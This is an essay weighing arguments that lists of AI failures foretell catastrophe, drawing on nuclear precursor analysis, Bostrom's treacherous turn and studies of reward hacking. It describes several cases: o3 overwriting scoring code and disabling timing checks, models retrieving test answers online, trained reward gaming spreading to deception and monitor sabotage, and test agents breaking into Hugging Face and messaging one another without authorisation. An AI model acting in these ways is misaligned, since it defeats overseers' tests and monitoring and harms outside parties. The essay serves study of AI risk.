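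The Chemical Safety Board found warnings of a different kind. Liquid levels had been too high in most of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, and the same vent system had released flammable vapour at least eight times before. Those events rarely hurt anyone, so they hardly affected the injury rate, which mostly reflects accidents such as slips and cuts that have little to do with an overfilled tower. After the disaster, the American Petroleum Institute introduced a separate set of indicators for leaks and failed safety systems.

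This lesson applies to optimists as well as to Yampolskiy. The falling proportion of AI incidents caused by poor capability or robustness may be real progress, but it is no more reassuring about losing control of a very capable system than a low rate of cuts and sprains was about the tower.

### Precursors in nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied accident precursors since 1979, which is more useful than counting accidents. Nuclear plants must report certain equipment failures and abnormal events. For the serious ones, analysts estimate how likely the event was to end in core damage, given what had already gone wrong and what protection remained.

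Suppose an event stops a reactor's normal cooling and also disables one of its two backup pumps. If the other pump fails to start one time in a hundred, and the operators then fail to improvise another source of water one time in ten, the conditional probability of core damage is

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. When the event is a fault that went unnoticed for some time, the analysts estimate how much it raised the probability of core damage during that time. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's lid in one place, leaving only a thin steel lining. Nobody was hurt, but the NRC estimated that the fault had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core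 damage.

An earlier event at the same plant shows why the method makes sense. In September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and the operators misread the state of the cooling system and cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and they found the valve within about twenty minutes. An injury count for the event would have been zero. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a plant from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the water. That reactor had been running at nearly full power, and about half its core melted.

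Analysts can also add the probabilities together to estimate how often core damage happens. If the precursors over *T* years of reactor operation have probabilities *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the estimate is Σ*c<sub>i</sub>* / *T*. The programme's first report, in 1982, examined some 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. It estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per thousand reactor-years. The nuclear industry thought this was much too high, and the argument was largely about the probabilities of particular steps. It is hard to argue so specifically about a curve on a timeline.

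### What the same method would need for AI

An AI version would need a denominator comparable to reactor-years, complete reports, and a model of how a disaster happens.

For these reports to exist, somebody would have to tell a regulator about events that did no harm. Wei and Heim's framework for designing AI incident reporting covers how far a risk must materialise before anyone has to report it, and it includes events that could have caused harm. Booth notes that the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI require developers to report only the most serious incidents. McGregor writes on the AI Incident Database's site that companies collect bug reports and user complaints, but he thinks product liability gives them a reason not to record these as incidents.

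The model would have to start from a defined disaster. Nuclear engineers agree on what counts as core damage. For AI the equivalent might be a system that runs on computers its developer does not control and that nobody can shut down, or a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity for weeks. Analysts would then have to list the steps that lead to each outcome and the safeguards that could interrupt them.

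A precursor analyst might start with Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database. In late October 2026 a safety-testing firm, Trajectory Labs, was evaluating publicly available AI models. According to the entry, its agents tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. An ordinary count would give this the same weight as Incident 1819, in which an altered video showed a Slovenian surgeon recommending a product, Detoxil Water. A precursor analyst would treat the two very differently. For the first, the analyst would ask how likely the agents' exploits were to work, whether anyone would have noticed in time, whether the firm could have stopped the agents, and what they would have done next.

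Software tests could give rough answers to some of these questions, but what the agents would have done next is much harder to estimate. Multiplying the probabilities is also a problem. One flood can knock out both of the reactor's backup pumps, but engineers can allow for such common causes. An AI system looking for a way round its safeguards might find one weakness that defeats several of them, or use the first safeguard it gets past to disable the next. Three safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred will all fail together once in a million attempts if they are independent, but once in a hundred if whatever defeats one also defeats the others.

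## The argument from generality

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had another route to catastrophe, which needs neither dates nor a trend. It runs as follows:

1. An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X.
2. A general AI is a superset of all narrow AIs, so it will have all their failures, combinations of those failures, and new ones.
3. The mistakes of a general AI can affect everything.
4. Its safety must therefore hold without exception, and people get only one chance to achieve that.
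5. Nothing holds without exception, so we should expect a catastrophe.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker hedge more than this. They write that one failure of a superintelligent system "may" be catastrophic, and they allow that general AI could turn out to be impossible to build or indifferent to people. But they expect confinement and other safeguards only to delay failure. Yampolskiy later used the timeline's forecast in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) as evidence that nobody will be able to control advanced AI.

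### Whether every AI eventually fails

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker drew the "fail to do X" generalisation from their sixteen entries, and admitted that it may seem trivial. They also proposed a version for security, the "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which holds that every security system will eventually fail, and supported it with a long list of picked locks, prison escapes, forged banknotes and hijacked aircraft. They added, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." That makes the theorem impossible to refute, because one can always say that a system that has held so far will fail later. *On Controllability of AI* quotes it as the "Fundamental Thesis of Security", which is a better name because nobody has proved it.

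Probability theory gives the claim some support. If a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent, the probability of at least one failure in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.001, the probability is 9.5 per cent after 100 uses, 63 per cent after 1,000 and more than 99 per cent after 5,000. For any fixed *p* above zero, it approaches 1 as the number of uses grows.

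But *p* can change over time. A system with a constant 1 per cent risk of failing each year has a 63 per cent chance of failing within a century. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and engineers halve it every year, the chance that the system ever fails is just under 2 per cent. For some tasks *p* can be zero. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's own list of AI achievements includes the computers that learned to play a perfect game of checkers in 2007. A program that plays perfectly can lose only because of a bug or a hardware fault, and neither is a failure of intended intelligence.

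The wait for an accident may also be too long to matter. Williams and Yampolskiy's *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* discusses normal accident theory, Charles Perrow's 1984 claim that accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. High reliability theory is about the exceptions, organisations that avoid major accidents for long periods through redundancy, constant training and a culture of vigilance. The paper quotes Shrivastava and colleagues, who tried to reconcile the two theories. They picture layers of safety as slices of cheese with moving holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. They say that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if this takes far longer than anyone will run the system. If a plant has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster each year and closes after thirty years, its lifetime risk is 0.003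 per cent.

The same work also supports Yampolskiy on one point. When nothing goes wrong for years, staff slowly abandon the written procedures for quicker ones. When an emergency then requires everyone to work closely together, they no longer can. So a good safety record can itself raise *p*.

This calculation doesn't address severity, because the formula has no term for harm. It gives the same 63 per cent for a joke-writing program and a reactor controller. Estimating the risk of catastrophe requires a separate probability, *q*, that a use ends in a catastrophic failure. If one failure in a million is catastrophic and *p* is still 0.001, then *q* is one in a billion, and 1,000 uses carry a one-in-a-million risk. A billion uses, which a popular chatbot could reach quickly, bring the risk back to 63 per cent. A tiny *q* is therefore not reassuring in itself, but somebody still has to show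 that *q* is above zero, and the timeline can't be used to do that, because none of its sixteen failures was a catastrophe. That record is consistent with failures never being catastrophic, but also with a tenth of them being catastrophic, since sixteen random failures would then include no catastrophe 19 per cent of the time.

### The predictions of 2016

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker thought they could use the generalisation to predict future failures, and gave eight examples, on subjects from sarcasm detection to sex robots. One was that AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients "in a way a real doctor would not". As Scott and Yampolskiy note, a 2018 report found that IBM's Watson had recommended unsafe cancer treatments.

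*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a closer match. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Its training data included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so the tool had partly learned to detect that a doctor had made the diagnosis.

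Another prediction was that employee screening software would be biased "and thus hire low performers". Amazon's experimental hiring tool was biased against women, but that doesn't show the people it preferred were worse at the job. The prediction that a Mars explorer would misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater has come true only loosely. In January 2024, NASA's Ingenuity helicopter lost track of its position over almost featureless sand and damaged its rotor blades on landing.

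Several of the other predictions could hardly have failed. One is that joke software will "occasionally" be unfunny, and another is that virtual worlds "may not be compelling", but human comedians and game designers also fail in these ways. The prediction about doctors is more useful because it concerns the kind of mistake an AI makes, not just that it makes some.

### Whether general AI inherits narrow failures

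Almost by definition, a general AI can do whatever narrow AIs can do, but it doesn't follow that it will make all their mistakes. An adult can do everything a six-year-old can without making the same mistakes. The inference would work if a general AI were made up of narrow programs. This is partly true of a chatbot that passes arithmetic to a calculator, so the chatbot will repeat any error the calculator makes.

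A good test case from the timeline is Siri, which responded to "call me an ambulance" by calling the user Ambulance. It had evidently matched the words "call me" to its command for setting a nickname. Scott and Yampolskiy describe this as Siri's "initial response", which suggests that Apple had fixed it by 2019. Today's general chatbots use large language models, which predict text from its whole context and don't need a template for each command. People who write "call me an ambulance" nearly always want one, so a current model is very unlikely to take it as a nickname, unless the user is obviously setting up the old joke. A chatbot with no telephone connection could still only advise the user to ring the emergency number.

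Other kinds of failure on the timeline have recurred in later systems. Seven years after Tay, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, Sydney, that behaved erratically in long conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. They also think that nobody tested Google's Gemini image generator on historical figures before its release.

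The 2013 entry about phantom objects suggests why some failures persist. Williams and Yampolskiy summarise work by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that image classifiers rely partly on features that people can't see but that help to identify objects. Altering those features can change the classification without visibly changing the picture. Networks trained to ignore them are harder to fool but less accurate. The failure therefore comes partly from features that make the network accurate, so more capability won't necessarily remove it. Scott and Yampolskiy conclude from such cases that systems that do human tasks in non-human ways will fail unpredictably.

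More advanced systems can also fail in ways that simpler ones cannot. Williams and Yampolskiy give an example from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers began to use adaptive controllers, which adjust their own model of the machine they run. While the machine ran steadily, its readings contained too little information to keep the model accurate, and the model drifted. Eventually the controller "burst" into wild oscillation. The oscillation produced informative readings, the model recovered, and the oscillation stopped. A thermostat can't fail like this because it has no such model. The designers could not predict the bursts, because they happened only when the controller was running the real machine.

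Combinations of tools are another plausible source of new failures. A system with 10 tools has 45 pairs that might interact badly, and one with 100 tools has 4,950. So Yampolskiy and Spellchecker were probably wrong that a general AI would have all the old failures and probably right that it would have new ones. Their argument depends only on the new ones, but the timeline can't include those because it lists past failures.

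### Breadth and power

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write that general AIs "can make mistakes impacting everything". But their own example of general intelligence is an average person, whose mistakes affect very little. The damage a mistake can do depends on how much power its maker has. A commentary excerpted in OODA Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat Yet* (2015) makes the same point about narrow software, arguing that even mediocre programs can do a lot of damage if people give them enough control, and that a bug in a car is worse than a bug in a grocery list.

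Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Capabilities could give a system power, and enough power could lead to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power, for instance by giving it access only to what it needs, making its actions reversible and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

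In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses the incident and argues that similar ones should not go unreported. A break-in at one company is much smaller than a mistake that affects everything, but the agents' capability gave them power that nobody had granted. Williams and Yampolskiy's 2021 claim that AI could do harm only with the power that people put directly in its control is therefore no longer quite true.

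Scott and Yampolskiy make a version of the argument that doesn't depend on generality. They write that the more complex a system becomes, the larger the task people may assign to it, and so the larger the consequences when it fails. A program might write an unfunny joke today, screening software might hire the wrong people tomorrow, and a security system might fail to protect a national power grid from cyberattack next week.

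This is an improvement, since it ties the harm to the task rather than to how clever the system is. It still assumes that people will assign the larger tasks. In an earlier paper, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. They think organisations are slow to adopt complex models where mistakes have serious consequences, largely because of safety. Their evidence is from 2025 and earlier, and competition could speed up adoption.

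Failing to do X is also different from doing something terrible. If the system that protects the power grid fails, an attack gets through, but the grid is no worse off than if the system had never existed, unless the operators had dismantled their older defences because they trusted the new one. Most scenarios in which general AI causes a catastrophe involve a system that does something harmful very effectively. "Fail to do X" covers that, but it also covers a system that does nothing at all.

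### Only one chance

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that the goal of cybersecurity is to reduce the number of successful attacks, while the goal of AI safety has to be zero, because people either control a superintelligent system or they don't, and if they lose control there is no second attempt. They also think nobody could test such a system the usual way, by releasing an almost finished version and collecting complaints. They concede that the best anyone could achieve is a system that is probably safe, which by their own standard isn't enough. They still reject a ban on general AI as impracticable, though they believe narrow AI could provide most of the benefits.

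The argument uses "failure" in two senses. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker count unfunny jokes as failures when they say that every AI eventually fails, but they mean people losing control for good when they say there is only one chance. A superintelligent system would presumably tell a bad joke at some point without killing anyone. So the near-certainty of ordinary failures doesn't make loss of control nearly certain.

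The claim that there is only one chance is reasonable for loss of control itself. If a system can stop people from correcting it or switching it off, they can't learn from the mistake and try again. But developers don't start with such a system. They have already had several chances to learn from fairly general systems, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The key question is whether lessons from a system that people can stop still apply to one that they can't.

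Narayanan and Kapoor reject the goal of zero failures. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, on their site AI as Normal Technology, they argue that institutions should react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee rather than try to prevent all harm, an approach they call resilience. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) uses the early internet as an example. Worms did billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites. Companies responded with better browsers, faster patches and rewards for people who reported vulnerabilities, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers.

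Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the AI transition won't be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Resilience clearly helps with harm a society can recover from. It helps against Yampolskiy's scenario only if hardened systems stop an AI before it becomes too powerful for anyone to stop, and Narayanan and Kapoor think hardened systems would.

### How much a list of narrow failures can tell us

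Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write of safety failures that "for AGI it is fundamentally different". This is in tension with their method, because the more different general AI is from narrow AI, the less we can learn about it from a record of narrow failures.

Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a probability, makes this precise. Let *D* be the hypothesis that general AI will be catastrophically dangerous, *S* the hypothesis that it will be safe, and *L* the existence of a list like the 2016 timeline. Then

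P(*D* | *L*) = P(*L* | *D*) P(*D*) / (P(*L* | *D*) P(*D*) + P(*L* | *S*) P(*S*)).

Suppose someone thinks beforehand that there is a 10 per cent chance that general AI will be dangerous. If it will be, a list of failures by 2016 was almost certain, say 99 per cent likely. But the list was also very likely if general AI will be safe, because early versions of nearly every technology go wrong. Let that be 95 per cent. The probability of danger after seeing the list is

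0.099 / (0.099 + 0.855) ≈ 0.104.

If a list of narrow AI failures has a 99 per cent chance of existing if general AI is dangerous and a 95 per cent chance if it is safe, finding one raises the probability of danger from 10 per cent to about 10.4 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the result depends mainly on the ratio between 99 and 95. To raise a 10 per cent probability to 50 per cent, evidence has to be nine times as likely if general AI is dangerous as if it is safe. That would take 54 independent lists of this strength, and the real lists aren't independent because they borrow entries from one another.

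One could object that 95 per cent is too high, because general AI may be safe only if developers are unusually careful, and careful developers would have let fewer failures through. If the list was only 50 per cent likely given a safe future, it would raise the estimate from 10 per cent to 18 per cent. But this larger change depends on a connection between the care that a chatbot team took in 2016 and the care that the builders of general AI will take later.

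The best defence of Yampolskiy is that he doesn't need the list to show that general AI is catastrophic. The list could show that designers don't foresee everything, and separate reasoning about superintelligence could show that the stakes are higher. That position is coherent, but the argument then depends almost entirely on the separate reasoning, and a reader who finds that reasoning unconvincing has little reason to change their mind because of failures like the ambulance.

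### The treacherous turn

Some people think a record of narrow failures could even be misleading. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher imagines a future in which AI systems gradually take over driving and military work. Occasionally a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the systems' poor judgement, and many people call for smarter ones. The smarter systems have fewer accidents, and everyone concludes that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

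Researchers then build an early general AI and test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment. It behaves well, and its behavior improves as its intelligence increases. People who warned of disaster have been wrong for decades, so the researchers release it, and it destroys them. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn and writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". Cooperating serves an AI's goals while it is weak, but once it is strong enough it no longer needs to cooperate.

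The AI doesn't have to plan this from the start. Bostrom describes one whose goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do that only by being helpful, and the sponsor likes it more as it becomes more capable. Eventually it is intelligent enough to realise that it could put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. He also suggests that an AI might deliberately malfunction in an interesting way, so that the engineers who study the failure trust their next design too much. If that happened, a list of AI failures could include one that the AI had staged to deceive the engineers.

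Bostrom and Yampolskiy both expect danger from general AI, but in Bostrom's story accidents become rarer beforehand, while Yampolskiy predicts that they will become more frequent and more serious. Both could be partly right, since accidents per system can fall while the total rises. But we can't count both a rise and a fall in failures as warnings, because if either could precede a catastrophe, neither is much evidence that one is coming.

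Bostrom's argument also has this weakness, since he expects good behaviour from a treacherous AI and anyone would expect it from a safe one. His story shows only that a good accident record couldn't rule out a treacherous AI, not that one is likely. Better evidence would have to come from other sources, such as examining how a system works internally or checking whether it behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching.

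### Incompetence or danger

A more common objection is that the systems on the lists failed because they performed badly, and that bad systems don't take over the world. *The AI risk repository* gives four main reasons an AI may perform worse than expected. It may lack a skill, meet conditions its training didn't cover, break down when its input changes in unusual ways, or contain an unnoticed design error. Nearly everything on the 2016 timeline fits one of these. The repository has a separate category for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, and it suggests that the worst scenarios involving dangerous capabilities would come from several of them together.

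On this reading, the lists are a reason to worry about people who trust bad systems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs a version of this view as the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, current and near-future AI poses serious risks to society only in combination with human limitations, such as believing the hype, making poor decisions or regulating badly, so serious harm is more likely than extinction. If AI does threaten humanity's existence, it will probably do so by slowly worsening existing problems, and this worsening is more urgent than a speculative takeover.

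The objection is right about the list but less convincing as a general rule, because a system can be bad at what its designers want and very good at something else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face failed to stay inside their test, but they were competent hackers. Human frailty also doesn't rule out danger from general AI, because somebody who believes the hype about a system's safety may release it too early, more or less as happens in Bostrom's story.

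### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades and under human control. They think people will adopt AI slowly where mistakes matter, so there will be time to discover failures while they are still small.

They apply this to the fear that a powerful AI might take an instruction too literally. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. No organisation would give such a system control over anything important, because it would have to work well on less important tasks first. In this account, a list of embarrassing failures is a sign that this process works.

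Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its users' intentions, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, because we can't find out whether a war is already on its way by observing more. Narayanan and Kapoor also think nobody can put a meaningful probability on catastrophe from AI. An insurer can price car insurance from past accidents, but there is no comparable class of past events for AI. They would therefore object both to the 10 per cent in the Bayes example and to using the timeline to revise it.

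Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the sepsis tool counts against them. It passed internal tests and reached hospitals, where it missed most of the patients it was meant to find. Tests in less important settings catch a failure only if the system fails there too, and Bostrom describes an AI that passes every test on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, that developers can examine a system's internals, and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour.

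The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the agents harmed an outside company during a test, before anyone had decided whether to trust them with anything. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against deliberate misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. The same would be true of an agent that escaped from its developer.

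*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is therefore continuous with earlier technologies. Its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be correct, but because AI is abnormal and the West can't safely slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument, and they say they don't know what will follow the world they describe, in which AI is much more advanced than today's but not superintelligent.

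They also discuss the boat that circled a lagoon for points. They accept that a system trained to maximise a single score over a long period is especially prone to such behaviour, but expect the behaviour to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended real situations. The attack on Hugging Face fits this view poorly, since those agents went beyond their test and were effective enough to get in.

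## The argument from a shared mechanism

The boat in the lagoon and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were both after a score. A third argument from the lists to catastrophe starts from this likeness. It needs no rising trend, and it doesn't assume that general AI inherits the mistakes of narrow AI, only that developers train both in the same way:

1. The objective that designers write down differs from the one they have in mind.
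2. A system that optimises the written objective exploits the difference.
3. Stronger optimisers exploit it more.
4. Developers will train general AI in this way and let it act in the world.
5. Some of its exploits will be catastrophic, and nobody will catch them in time.

Krakovna and colleagues argued for the first three claims in 2020 but did not predict a catastrophe. The lists are better evidence for this argument than for the other two.

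### What examples can prove

One well-documented case is enough to show that designers sometimes write the wrong objective and that systems sometimes exploit the mistake. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside while the arm wasn't touching the block, and the arm turned the red block upside down. To rule this out, the reward would also have had to require that the red block be right side up and that its bottom line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily forget to write down conditions this obvious.

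Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, suggest that such mistakes are common partly because people who write a reward often mix what they want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. The targets in the boat race are an example, since hitting them normally accompanied racing.

The lists don't show how often a flawed objective leads to trouble. People submit a case to Krakovna's spreadsheet only when a system has gamed its reward, so it leaves out slightly wrong rewards that worked well enough. Sixty cases of gaming could have come from a hundred flawed rewards or from a hundred thousand. To measure the rate, somebody has to write flawed rewards on purpose and report what happened with all of them.

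### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this with four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, the arcade game Riverraid and the blood sugar of a patient with diabetes. For each, they defined a "true" reward, representing what the designer wanted, and one or more flawed substitutes. They trained agents on a substitute and then scored them on the true reward. To vary the strength of the optimiser, they repeated the training with larger neural networks, the largest of which were 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

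| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | Did larger networks do worse on the true reward? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for accelerating | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
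| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood sugar | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The agent that was rewarded for average speed controlled a car joining a motorway. With a small network it learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. With a large one it learned to stop on the slip road and stay there, because this earned more reward. As an invented example, suppose that the car merges and all twenty cars cover a kilometre at 25 metres per second. The average speed is 25 and the average journey takes 40 seconds. If the car waits instead, the other nineteen can drive at 30, so the average speed, counting the stopped car, rises to 28.5. But if that car takes ten minutes to cover the kilometre, the average journey takes about 62 seconds.

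Five of the nine flaws did damage as the networks grew, and four did not. One of those four, the Riverraid reward that undervalued smooth movement, did damage when Pan and colleagues varied the length of training instead of the size of the network. The count includes the flaws that did no damage, but it still doesn't measure how often ordinary designers' mistakes do damage, because Pan and colleagues chose the flaws.

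Two of the five also depend on whose wishes define the true reward. The blood-sugar agent lowered the patient's health risk, but it counts as a failure because a poorer patient might have preferred the cheaper treatment. The epidemic agent imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it counts as a failure because a government would find this unpopular.

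The sudden drops matter more for catastrophic risk. At a certain size, the network switched to a different strategy and its true reward fell sharply. Extending the trend from the smaller networks would not have predicted this, which weakens the hope that a timeline of small failures will give warning of a large one. Pan and colleagues also tested several automatic detectors, and each scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50.

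### Language models that cheat on tests

Pan's agents were narrow. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, is a language model that reasons at length and can write and run code for almost any purpose. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested o3 and found that it cheated. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, another name for specification gaming.

In one example from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out, and switched off the step the software needed to measure its running time. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always gave full marks. This is close to the control over the reward channel that Krakovna had not yet seen in a real agent, although METR points out that its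 test scores are not rewards. METR thinks the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and kept doing it in similar surroundings.

o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on METR's broad collection of software tasks. On a smaller set of AI research tasks it cheated more than 43 times as often, which is about 30 per cent of runs, and on one of these tasks it eventually cheated every time. METR suggests that o3 could read the whole scoring function in the research tasks, and also that those tasks were harder. A single figure for how often a model cheats therefore says little without the task it came from.

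Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which had no idea what a race was, o3 knew what its users wanted. After it had planned to copy the answer in the graphics task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes. METR also ran one task 20 times as written and 20 times with each of several additions to the prompt. o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs of the original version, 19 when told to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, 16 when told not to cheat, and 14 when told not to reward hack. It also planned to cheat in 14 runs when the prompt explained that the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease. With so few runs, the difference between 14 and 16 is not meaningful.

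This weakens the objection that the systems on the lists were merely incompetent. METR still called the behaviour "relatively benign", because o3 described its tricks openly and its programs usually failed in obvious ways.

METR may have missed some cheating, though. It compared two ways of finding cheating in an older model's runs, checking unusually high scores and having another model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases, the score check found one more, and the transcript reading found two more. Ecologists estimate an animal population from two catches by multiplying the sizes of the catches and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. Here that gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 cases, of which METR found five. But the formula assumes that the two methods miss cases independently, and a well-hidden cheat would probably escape both, so the true number may be higher.

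### Whether stronger models cheat more

The claim that stronger optimisers exploit a flaw more could mean that they do it more often or more skilfully. The evidence that they do it more often is mixed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) compares several studies for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Researchers using a test called ImpossibleBench found the same general pattern, but their exception was Anthropic's Claude models. A third group, using SpecBench, found that more capable models cheated less.

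A model that can solve a task honestly has less reason to cheat on it. One benchmark study in Rogero's review found that models which don't cheat on ordinary tasks may cheat on harder versions. The rate of cheating therefore depends on how hard the task is for the model, and developers keep giving better models harder tasks.

The evidence for more skilful cheating is stronger. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice worked out which published test it was taking, found the answers online and decoded them. It had tried and failed in sixteen other runs. In June, Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems, and judged that 63 per cent of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. This is more a problem for the test than for the model's users, since a programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug would normally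 use it. Cheating also occurs outside tests. The research organisation Transluce searched transcripts of real coding sessions for models lying about their success or weakening checks on their work, and classed nearly 2 per cent of the sessions as severe.

Rogero also describes an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025. A model that had learned to game its rewards in training also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt the systems that monitored it and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behavior in casual conversation but not in more complex tasks. The experiment adds a step to the argument that none of the lists could supply, namely that an exploit harmless in itself, such as a faked coding test, may make a system more dangerous in situations unrelated to coding tests.

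Anthropic also found a partial remedy. When developers told the model during training that gaming the reward was acceptable, it still learned to game, but the other misbehaviour mostly did not appear. The usual explanation is that the model was then following instructions instead of learning to defy them. Rogero writes that researchers poorly understand why the remedy works, and that later work has found gaps in it.

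### Three scores for one model

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) could not settle on a value because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours (with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400) if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three estimates reliable.

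So gaming can also spoil the tests developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release. In this case METR relied instead on other benchmarks and the general trend in AI, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

METR found the cheating reassuring in one way, because the model cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company, which OpenAI shared with METR. METR thought OpenAI would therefore probably also notice something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. Good behaviour is no comfort in Bostrom's story either. METR says that deep access to a company's internal systems would settle the matter, but an ordinary test before release doesn't provide that. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and could legally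 have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

When METR published this on 26 June, agents in OpenAI's training runs had been leaving one another unauthorised messages for six weeks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An OpenAI team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who later dealt with the problem did not understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

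In July OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and has to use it to retrieve hidden data. Some of the tasks are impossible because the weakness can't be used in that way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but account for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves during the break-in.

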